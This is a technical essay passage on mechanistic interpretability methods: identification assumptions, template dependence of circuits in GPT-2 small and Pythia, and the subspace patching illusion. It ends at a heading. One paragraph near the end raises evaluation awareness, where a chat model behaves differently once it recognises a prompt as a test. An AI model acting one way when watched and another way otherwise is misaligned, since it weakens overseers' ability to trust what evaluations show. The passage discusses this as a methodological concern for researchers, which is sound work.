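An estimand is identified if the evidence and assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers in the field rarely state these assumptions. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and the score reflects the behaviour in question. A large patching effect doesn't test any of these, since the effect could have passed through the normally unused pathway.

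Lin and Liu first audited ten papers on circuits, probes, causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders, with one person doing the coding. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim requires, and three more did so partially. Two people then independently coded 30 papers and also found none with a section on identification assumptions.

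The larger audit adds little on this point. Its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract could hardly contain a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.26). The smaller audit is better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately and don't claim that the papers represent the field. At least one of its codings also seems harsh, because Lin and Liu recorded no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues, who did test whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the test.

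The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want the abstract to say whether a paper makes a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. A numbered section should list the assumptions, with the reasons for believing each one. For each core assumption, authors should offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. One objection is that such sections would soon become boilerplate, which Lin and Liu hope to prevent with guidance for reviewers.

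Their list for patching has a gap, however. None of the three assumptions concerns the inputs, so a paper could state all of them and still leave open which prompts its result covers. Asiaee's method closes this gap by requiring researchers to declare the population of tests before they estimate anything. In Asiaee's notation, the estimand is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

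Here D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, Asiaee defines Y as the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes, clipped to [0, 1].

The method then puts a confidence interval around the average. Ordinary intervals are valid only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance, but researchers often check as they go and stop once the results look good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 13 heads for the indirect-object task recovered an estimated 97.2% of the gap. With 95% confidence, 102 tests were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for at least 95%.

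This guarantee covers the average of the chosen score over D and Π. It doesn't cover other prompts, and Asiaee says it doesn't establish whether the score captures the mechanism. The number of tests needed also doesn't show how broad the population is. For a simple interval with a number of tests fixed in advance, Asiaee gives the bound n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the margin of error and δ the permitted chance of being wrong. So 738 tests give a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, whether the prompts come from one template or from all of Wikipedia.

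The choice of population can make a large difference. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by reducing one layer from 512 units to 256. The test swapped activations between two images in both the original and compressed networks, then checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, they agreed in 98.4% of cases. At 50%, they agreed in only 55.9%. The networks were the same in both tests, so calling the compressed one "faithful" or "unfaithful" would be incomplete without giving the swap probability.

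Researchers can also focus the tests on interventions that seem likely to fail, and Asiaee's method corrects the average for this. But the inputs still come from D, so researchers won't find failures on kinds of sentences that the templates never produce.

### Inputs that leave the algorithm open

A restricted set of inputs can leave the algorithm undetermined even if the researcher tests every input in the set and makes no errors. Suppose a network takes two bits and returns one, and we only ever give it (0,0) and (1,1):

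| Input | AND | OR | Copy the first bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first two inputs, all three algorithms give the same outputs. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a group of hypotheses that no available test can tell apart. Adding (0,1) distinguishes OR from the other two, and adding (1,0) then distinguishes AND from copying.

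The same thing can happen with sentences. In the indirect-object prompts, the person who gives the drink is always the one whose name occurs twice, so the rules "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name of the person who isn't giving" produce the same word on every prompt.

Patching can help, because it can create combinations inside the network that never occur in the inputs. If we patch only the first bit from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0), the later layers receive a 1 and a 0. An AND network will return 0, while the OR and copying networks will return 1. The reverse patch, from (0,0) into (1,1), then distinguishes OR from copying. But we have to know where the network holds the first bit separately from the second, and prompts in which the two bits always vary together don't help us find that out.

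The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that interventions in the wrong place can fail to expose a wrong explanation. It describes a small program that copies its first bit to an intermediate variable and from there to the output, so the second bit has no effect on the output. A proposed explanation has the same structure but treats the second bit as the input. On (0,0) and (1,1), where the two bits are equal, the explanation passes the tests that intervene on the intermediate variable. For example, if we set that variable to 1 while the input is (0,0), the program and the explanation both output 1. On the input (1,0), however, the explanation predicts 0 and the program returns 1. The post concludes that causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues and others define it, doesn't generally capture a program's mechanism.

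One reply is that this is unsurprising, because causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. It gives a way to construct, for any finite set of inputs, a second program that fits the explanation on those inputs but behaves differently on a new one. The construction is artificial, but it shows that tests alone can't establish an algorithm for all inputs. We also have to assume that the network doesn't treat untested inputs in some unrelated way.

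Another commenter suggests attaching a condition to the explanation, in this case that the two bits are equal. The author answers that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism on those inputs. That seems right if the explanation is causal. Saying that the second bit causes the output means that changing it alone would change the output, which is false even when the bits are equal. Researchers should describe the explanation with its condition as a reliable way to predict the output.

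### An average can describe only some of the prompts

An average can mislead about inputs inside the population as well as outside it. If a component adds 2 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and nothing on the other half, the mean effect is 1. Someone who sees only the mean may conclude that the component has a moderate effect on every prompt.

The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports a case from the indirect-object task. It involves a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Causal analysis on the full set of prompts suggested that one feature was involved in the task. Its activation patterns then showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts, where the repeated name comes first in the opening pair. "When John and Mary went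 to the store, John gave a drink to" is a BABA prompt, while the same sentence with "Mary and John" is not.

The feature may well have a real function, such as marking that the repeated name came first, but it would be wrong to describe it as a feature for the whole task. According to the note, the larger circuit containing this feature is probably not unduly affected, though this hasn't been rigorously tested.

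The note's other example is worse because the effects on different prompts have opposite signs. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers one way. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect increased smoothly with the strength of the vector, but on a significant fraction of the questions the effect was the opposite of what was intended. Effects that cancel out in an average are also a known problem in causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activations with ones a hypothesis treats as equivalent.

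How much we can infer about individual prompts from an average depends on the score. Asiaee's recovery score can't exceed 1, so a mean of 0.972 implies that at most about 6% of the prompts have a recovery of one half or less. A mean logit difference gives no such limit, because a few very large values can offset many small ones. However, Asiaee's score doesn't distinguish a patch that pushes the answer the wrong way from one that has no effect.

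The simplest remedy is to report the spread of the effect along with its mean, as the note recommends. The note also warns against removing prompts until the spread looks small, because that would be choosing the data to fit the conclusion. A more thorough remedy is to analyse each prompt separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. If half the prompts were BABA prompts, a component that appeared only in their circuits would be dropped at a threshold of 90%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) instead groups examples that the model seems to process alike and finds a circuit for each group, so a component that matters in only one group still appears in that group's circuit.

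### Claims that stay local

A result on a narrow set of prompts can still be useful. One reply to the LessWrong post notes that models sometimes learn mechanisms that work for most inputs but fail on examples built to defeat them. An explanation of the typical case is useful if it states the conditions under which it holds.

Some conclusions need only one template. If GPT-2 small solves the John-and-Mary prompts with a particular group of heads, then a network trained on ordinary text can learn to solve them that way, whatever it does on other prompts. A single template can also refute a general claim, such as that a model always adds by carrying the one. Finding that the model doesn't carry on a suitable set of two-digit sums is enough to reject the claim, while finding that it does would be only weak evidence for it. Researchers comparing two methods for finding circuits also need a fixed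 set of prompts more than a representative one.

Joshi and colleagues agree that a method that works may be enough for exploration. They object when someone relies on the result elsewhere, especially where safety is at stake, because success on a test task is then useful only if it depends on something that also holds outside the test. This objection doesn't apply to a claim limited to the population its prompts were drawn from. For example, Wang and colleagues' patching result could be stated as "In GPT-2 small, on prompts from these 15 templates with names from this list, replacing the outputs of these four heads with those from a role-swapped prompt reverses the average preference between the two names." This is longer than "these heads tell the model which name to avoid", but another researcher can see from it what to vary to find out how far the result extends.

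## What happens when the template is changed

The most direct way to test how far a template result extends is to change the template and rerun the experiment. The researcher still knows the right answer to each new prompt and can still build matched pairs. A new template may change which components the model uses or what it computes with them, and one can change without the other. On altered John-and-Mary prompts, GPT-2 small used the same attention heads as before, but the algorithm researchers had proposed for them no longer worked. On a copying task, searches returned different circuits for different inputs, although the models apparently computed the same thing each time.

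### Repeating the second name

The three-step algorithm for the John-and-Mary task removes any name that occurs more than once and outputs the name that remains. Wang and colleagues' templates repeat only one name, so they don't test the algorithm on two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that repeat Mary's name as well, for instance by adding "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. The right answer is still Mary, but the algorithm removes both names and has nothing left to output. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times and John twice, and an algorithm that removed only the most frequent name would answer John.

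They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. They did this for GPT-2 small as a whole and for Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit with everything outside it ablated:

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

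The full model does worse on the new prompts but still gives the right name a higher probability, with odds of about 8 to 1 when the name Mary occurs twice and a little over 3 to 1 when it occurs three times. The circuit alone does almost as well as before, with odds of about 24 to 1 on the longest prompts.

The circuit's high score of 2.586 is a failure. A circuit is a hypothesis about how the full model reaches its answer, so its performance should rise and fall with the model's. When Mary occurs three times, the model's preference falls by about two thirds while the circuit's rises slightly, so the circuit misses the main effect of the change. On this measure it is further from a perfect match than a circuit with no preference between the names, which would score 0.

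The high score comes from ablating everything outside the circuit. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information about repetition only from the second "John", because no other path had much effect on the original prompts. The path from the second "Mary" to the same heads is outside the circuit, so the test ablates it. The remaining heads then receive the information that "John" is repeated, but not that "Mary" is. The S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject, "John".

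In the full model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit alone it attends more than twice as much to "John". Two other S-Inhibition Heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still usually gets the answer right.

More prompts from the original templates would not have revealed this problem. Those prompts contain only one repeated name, so ablating the paths from the other name has little effect. The score of 0.895 was correct for them. Wang and colleagues had tried prompts much like the new ones and found that the model did worse, but they did not run the circuit on them.

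Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that do describe the model on the new prompts. The circuit for two Marys contains all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 connections from the second "Mary". The circuit for three Marys adds another 10 from the third. The original connections make up 92% of the connections in the first new circuit and 85% in the second. The added connections lead to the same Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads that process the repetition of John's name, so GPT-2 small apparently uses the same heads to detect the repetition of either name.

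Some of this overlap comes from the procedure, because one experiment started from the original circuit and added connections to it. A separate search is better evidence. It used path patching, which patches individual routes between components, and the heads with the largest effects on the new prompts were again the ones Wang and colleagues had found.

The new circuits are less complete than the original, with faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.79. They also don't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues suspect that the choice depends on head 2.2, a Previous Token Head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first in the prompt. Both the model and the circuit do better when the correct name comes first. The claim that these heads perform the task extends to the new template, but on these prompts they can't be following the original algorithm of removing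 any name that occurs more than once.

### From two people to twenty

Binding is how a model connects things that belong together in a text, such as a person and her drink, so that it can later retrieve one from the other. The pointer to the first or second drink that Prakash and colleagues found is an example of retrieval by position, in which the model finds the answer by its place in a list. Most evidence for this mechanism came from lists of two or three such groups. Studies with seven groups also found it, but there it predicted the models' behaviour less well.

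A list of two items has no middle. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended the lists to 20 groups and designed counterfactual prompts that separate retrieval by position from two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word in the question to find the group that contains it. In the reflexive mechanism, the model uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word, wherever it appears in the list.

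A short version of their experiment shows how the prompts separate the three. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", and the answer is tea. The counterfactual is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?", and the answer is pie. The researcher copies the vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. The new answer depends on what that vector holds:

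| What the vector holds | What it leads to in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A position (the second group) | Joe's group | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ann's group | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word (pie) | The word "pie", in Pete's group | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's group, as before | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because a transformer's tokens can draw only on earlier ones. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" and the answer is Tim. "Tim" comes before "tea" earlier in the text, so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, and a search for the name that goes with tea would find nothing there. But the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve and follow when "tea" occurs again in the question.

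In this example, "pie" is also the right answer in the counterfactual run, so the patch might have copied the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used counterfactuals whose answer doesn't occur in the original prompt, for instance "cod" in place of "pie". If the patched vector held the answer, the model would now output "cod". It did not when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched one layer later. So the earlier vector held a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in the original prompt. The coffee story could not have revealed a pointer of this kind, because the drinks in its counterfactual were also absent from the original story.

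When the list had 20 groups and the patched position was near the beginning or end, position almost alone determined the answers of Gemma-2-2b-it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main model. When the patched position was in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers matched the predictions of the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Most of the rest came from groups close to the patched position, so the vector still indicated the approximate position but not the exact group.

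How much the other two mechanisms contribute depends on which word the question asks for. In a group such as "John performed rock music on the piano", the model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism to retrieve the first item and on the lexical mechanism to retrieve the last. It uses both for the middle item.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms into one causal model, which gives each group i a score:

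Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the position, so neighbouring groups also get some of the score. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of a single group. The researchers ran 150 patches for every combination of the three indices, which gave 8,000 average distributions over the 20 possible answers. They fitted the weights on 70% of these and used the rest for validation and testing.

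The combined model scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. A causal model that always picks the exact group at the patched position scored 0.44, which is worse than giving all 20 groups the same probability.

Comparing these two numbers exaggerates how much the additional mechanisms contribute, because the combined model also allows position to be imprecise. With the bell curve alone, the score is already between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asks for. With an exact position and the other two mechanisms, it is about 0.85. A close match therefore requires both the imprecise position and the two additional mechanisms. Removing the terms separately also supports the three-part account. Without the reflexive term, the score for the first item falls from 0.95 to 0.69, and without the lexical term, the score for the last item falls from 0.94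 to 0.75.

A better controlled experiment exposed the gap without using natural text. It used longer lists, and counterfactuals that make each mechanism predict a different word. A list of 20 people and their favourite foods is arguably less natural than a story about two people in a restaurant. But ordinary passages about food would rarely include a case in which jam, ale, pie and tea each support a different explanation.

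Varying the wording didn't reveal the gap either. In one test, the researchers chose each group's sentence at random from 12 phrasings, such as "the object was left in box" or "the object ended up in box", and the results hardly changed. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and across ten tasks in the two models they tested more widely. However, the influence of position on the middle groups gradually declined as the number of groups increased from 3 to 20.

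This suggests basing the change to the template on the proposed algorithm. If the algorithm finds answers by position, the researcher should add positions, and if it removes repeated names, the researcher should repeat more names. Adding a hundred new first names or a dozen new phrasings may not test the algorithm's assumptions. The earlier result is still good evidence about short lists, but the results on longer lists show that it doesn't describe binding in general.

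### Rare and common words

The logic of a copying task should not depend on how common the words are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 copying circuits across word-frequency bands. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and the model has to output the target. The researchers drew all the words in a prompt from one frequency band, used only lower-case words and matched word lengths across bands. In each of the five Pythia models, they searched for circuits three times per condition (the four bands and the control set), with new words and prompts each time.

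The first results suggested that circuits specialise by word frequency, and that models might have additional machinery for rare words. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections on average than two from different bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones.

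But the differences in structure were small compared with the noise in the search. The study measures overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. In Pythia-1.4b, the overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands, so repeating the search with new prompts changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did. Of the connections found in only one band's circuits, 87% to 93% appeared in just one of the three searches.

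Transfer tests then showed that most of the accuracy gain from these connections carried over to other bands. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, the gain averaged 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections instead raised accuracy by only 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

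How much accuracy the shared core recovers depends on how "shared" is defined. Connections that appear in all five conditions recover 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. The core that recovered nearly all of it in the larger models included every connection that appears in at least three of the five. If the search picks somewhat arbitrarily among equally good routes, a route that is usable on all bands may be missing from one band's circuit by chance. So the 14% is not evidence that the computation differs between bands.

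As with the repeated Marys, a circuit's score depends partly on what the researcher chooses to ablate. Suppose a search selects only one of a head's many outgoing connections. The study's strict "edge-level" test keeps only that connection, while its looser "source-level" test keeps all of them. Switching to the source-level test raises the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in Pythia-1.4b. An incomplete circuit can then look nearly complete because the test has restored most of what was missing.

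#### Could the tests have found a difference?

Finding no specialisation is informative only if the same tests would detect it where it exists. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt's earlier words and answer from a table it had memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and that the memorised answers depended on the MLPs in those layers.

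The procedure found two different mechanisms in all six models. Overlap was 0.789 between repeated searches for the same rule but only 0.211 between searches for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the tests can detect a clear difference. But the two rules were about as different as rules can be, and the models had only four layers, so a slight specialisation in a Pythia model might be harder to detect.

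A slight specialisation is hard to rule out. The connections unique to a band helped that band more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The difference disappeared when the researchers set ablated activations to zero, which suggests that it came from the original method of ablation. However, zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near chance, leaving little to compare. Replacing activations with averages also gave the original band no significant advantage, although in Pythia-1.4b the gain on other bands fell to 66% of the gain on the original band.

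Another limit is that the study's circuits consist of connections between components, so two bands could still use different token positions or different features inside the same component. The prompts also contain random words, so they don't test everything that distinguishes rare words in ordinary text, such as their meanings and typical contexts. Frequency did have one clear effect inside the models. The intermediate prediction settled on its final form 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78% to 90% of the way through for rare words.

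A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement found the same broad transfer, and the connections shared by most conditions again recovered almost all of the accuracy. But circuits for rare nouns were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models they transferred less well to common nouns than circuits for common nouns did to rare ones. The patterns that looked most like specialisation therefore seem to be specific to the copying task.

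### Different components or a different computation

Overlap between circuits is thus an unreliable guide to whether a model computes the same thing. The circuits for the repeated-name prompts share all 26 heads with the original circuit, but the original algorithm doesn't explain them. In Pythia-1.4b, the copying circuits are largely interchangeable even though they share little more than a third of their connections. Transfer tests and patches between conditions are better evidence because they show whether what researchers find on one set of inputs also works on another.

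If a circuit from one template works on another, that shows only that its components are sufficient there under the chosen kind of ablation. The 26-head circuit is sufficient in this sense on the repeated-name prompts, where it is more accurate than the full model. To show that the circuit also explains the model, the researcher has to check that both do worse on the same prompts, or that activations from one template have the predicted effect when patched into the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes such a patching test. Patching the last-position state from a run on one band into a run on another made the four larger models output the source prompt's target in at least 94% of cases, almost exactly as often as patching within a band.

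### Families of prompts

All these studies compare circuits for sets of prompts that the researchers defined in advance. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a circuit for each prompt and checks which circuits are similar. The method uses a single run of the model, without patching or counterfactual prompts. For each attention head, it divides the vectors the head reads into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. It then searches for a small set of these contributions, called signals, without which the head would stop attending to a given token.

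In one study, researchers generated 3,000 John-and-Mary prompts from 15 wordings, each with both orders of the names in the opening pair, and traced the circuits for those each model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller families by wording, with little sign of a division by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended somewhat to separate by name order, but many families included both name orders and several wordings.

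A researcher who tested only new wordings might therefore conclude that a circuit is stable in GPT-2 but unstable in Pythia-160M. The changes worth testing depend on the model as well as the task. The result for GPT-2 small is also consistent with the previous section's finding that one sparse-autoencoder feature was involved only in BABA prompts, where the repeated name comes first.

In GPT-2 small, Name Mover Head 9.9 appears in the typical circuit of both prompt families and copies the right name to the output in each, but the signals that guide its attention are quite different. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that an automatic labelling procedure describes as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the last token, which leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly".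 When the right name comes first in the pair, the circuit instead relies on signals with vaguer labels, such as tokens in parallel structures.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence from the copying task. One language model wrote the labels and another judged them, and in GPT-2 small only 63% of the signals passed a statistical test for having a meaningful label. The comparison of head 9.9 uses one representative circuit from each family. Franco and colleagues also didn't patch signals between families, so the two kinds of signal might still have the same effects.

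For Pythia-160M, the paper's own comparison of a typical circuit for prompts about "working at" a place with one for prompts about "commuting to" it suggests that some families differ only superficially. Most of the closest matches were between the same heads in both circuits, with similar signals but different words from the prompt. The families are clearest when the comparison includes the exact directions that carry the signals, and less clear when it includes only the heads. So the number of circuits counted as different depends partly on how finely the researcher describes them.

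Translation changes the wording more drastically. Franco and colleagues traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits separated first by the order of the names and then by language, so swapping two names changed the circuits more than replacing nearly every word in the sentence. This is another reason not to judge the size of a change by how different the prompts look.

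Researchers can reduce dependence on a template by using many from the start and keeping some for testing. For the same task, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an experiment that uses 165 sentence frames to look for relevant subspaces (sets of directions in the activations) in six models. It then tests the subspaces on 27 new frames with 40 new names, and on Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. This design can show whether a result depends on particular words or sentence frames. But each prompt still has two names, one of them repeated, so the new frames would not reveal the failure that Nainani and colleagues found by repeating both.

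A current model might also behave differently because it recognises a prompt as artificial, an ability known as evaluation awareness. This would affect results from any template that looks like a test, however much its wording varies. It matters little for copying, verb agreement or the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, which only predict the next word. It could matter a great deal for studies of refusal, honesty or sabotage in a chat model, since a circuit found on obvious tests might explain only how the model behaves when tested. To check for this, a researcher can write pairs of prompts that make the same request but differ in how much they look like a test. If the behaviour differs within the pairs, patching between them can help locate where looking like a test affects the answer. If it doesn't, the result applies only to the cues the researcher varied, because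 the more realistic prompt may still contain other signs of a test.

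## Natural prompts do not guarantee natural activations

Even if a researcher replaces templated prompts with sentences from Wikipedia, patching between them may create an activation that the model never produces on any text. A patch combines parts of two runs, and the combination may not resemble the activations that later layers normally receive. If it doesn't, the model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to how the model processes Wikipedia.

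### A pathway that no input uses

Suppose a component's activation has only two coordinates, a and b. On John-and-Mary prompts, a is 1 if the repeated name comes first in the opening pair and −1 if it comes second, but no later part of the network uses a. Later layers use b, and a positive value makes them act as if the repeated name came first, but b is 0 on every input. The model still solves the task because the position of the name also reaches the later layers by a route that bypasses this component.

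Researchers often patch only part of an activation, since a model may store a variable along a direction that mixes many coordinates. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along v:

patched = original + (p′ − p) v

Here p and p′ are the projections of the original and counterfactual activations onto v. If the original is (−1, 0), the counterfactual is (1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2, then p = −1/√2 and p′ = 1/√2. The difference p′ − p is √2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1) to the original, which gives (0, 1).

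| Patch | Resulting activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | none |
| b alone | (−1, 0) | none |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | none |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | as predicted |

The patch in the last experiment works through a pathway that the model doesn't use, because b is always 0 on real inputs. The results still look like a success. The later layers read b = 1 and treat the repeated name as the first one, as the researcher predicted. The reverse patch gives (0, −1) and changes the output the other way. The effect carries over to new names and wordings as long as a still tracks the position. A probe would also find the position along v, because the projection is positive for one order of the names and negative for the other.

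None of this depends on where the prompts come from. Both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are natural activations, and the prompts that produce them could be passages from novels or filled-in templates.

In the coffee story, an accidental result was unlikely because the prediction, "beer", was specific. That reasoning is weaker when an algorithm has searched many directions for one that produces the predicted answer. A search in this example would choose exactly v, because the change in b is proportional to the product of the direction's two coordinates, and that product is largest when the coordinates are equal.

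### The subspace illusion in GPT-2 small

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call this kind of result an interpretability illusion. In their terms, a is causally disconnected and b is dormant. They demonstrated the illusion with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to patch by maximising the predicted change in the output.

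They searched GPT-2 small's activations at the last token of the prompt for a representation of the repeated name's position. One search covered the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. It has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. The other search covered the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

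| Patch | Hidden neurons of the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching along the learned direction in the MLP removes almost half of the model's preference, while patching all the MLP's neurons at once slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect disappears without its disconnected part, which has no influence on the output by itself. This resembles the two-coordinate example.

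The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the two names, so close matching did not prevent the illusion. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular words doesn't explain it. They also searched for a direction in an MLP with random weights, then added the change that patching caused in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This direction had an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch of this kind is no evidence that the trained layer has.

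The success case in Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) is the residual stream, where all three patches have similar effects. Only the S-Inhibition Heads write different amounts along the learned direction for the two orders of the names, as the circuit predicts. In a longer version of the paper, they also calculated the direction to which the Name Mover Heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for unrelated directions. Everything the model computes at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch as it can bypass an MLP. One weakness is that almost any direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so the "disconnected part" here is only the part that three Name Mover Heads don't read.

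Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever one component passes a signal to a later one through the residual stream and an unused MLP lies between them. The MLP's input contains the signal, so its neurons will tend to vary with the signal. Its output weights can usually write in any direction, including the one that the later component reads. These are the two conditions the search needs to produce the illusion. The argument is informal, but many known circuits have this layout.

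They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A learned direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but removing the disconnected part eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that don't seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

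Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Some of them helped develop distributed alignment search, and Atticus Geiger is also an author of the 2024 version of the paper they criticise.

The learned MLP direction changed the model's choice between the two names in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failed search. Their own search in the residual stream reached about 70%. They also warn that the logit difference can change by a large percentage when nothing important has changed, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The warning is fair but hardly applies here, because GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.3, and a 46.7% reduction takes the odds from roughly 27 to 1 down to 6 to 1. Several heads carry the position signal, so one component would rarely reverse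 the answer alone. A researcher who relied on the logit difference could easily have taken this MLP for part of the circuit.

Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. The search learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to produce one particular answer, so it is no surprise that such a direction exists.

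Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it can reject a direction that the model uses. Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and multiplies them by the weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. The third value carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but removing the disconnected part from the patch lowers the output to 1.8.

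This result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives 5 and the direction passes the test. But the illusory direction in this network also passes, because the network's single output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. So the toy network shows that the test can accept bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

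The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a patch should establish. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a patch exploiting this variation reveals a fact about the network's geometry. That is true, and such a direction may be useful to someone who only wants to control the output. The illusion arises when the researcher concludes that the model normally uses this direction to carry the name's position.

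### Harmless and harmful divergence

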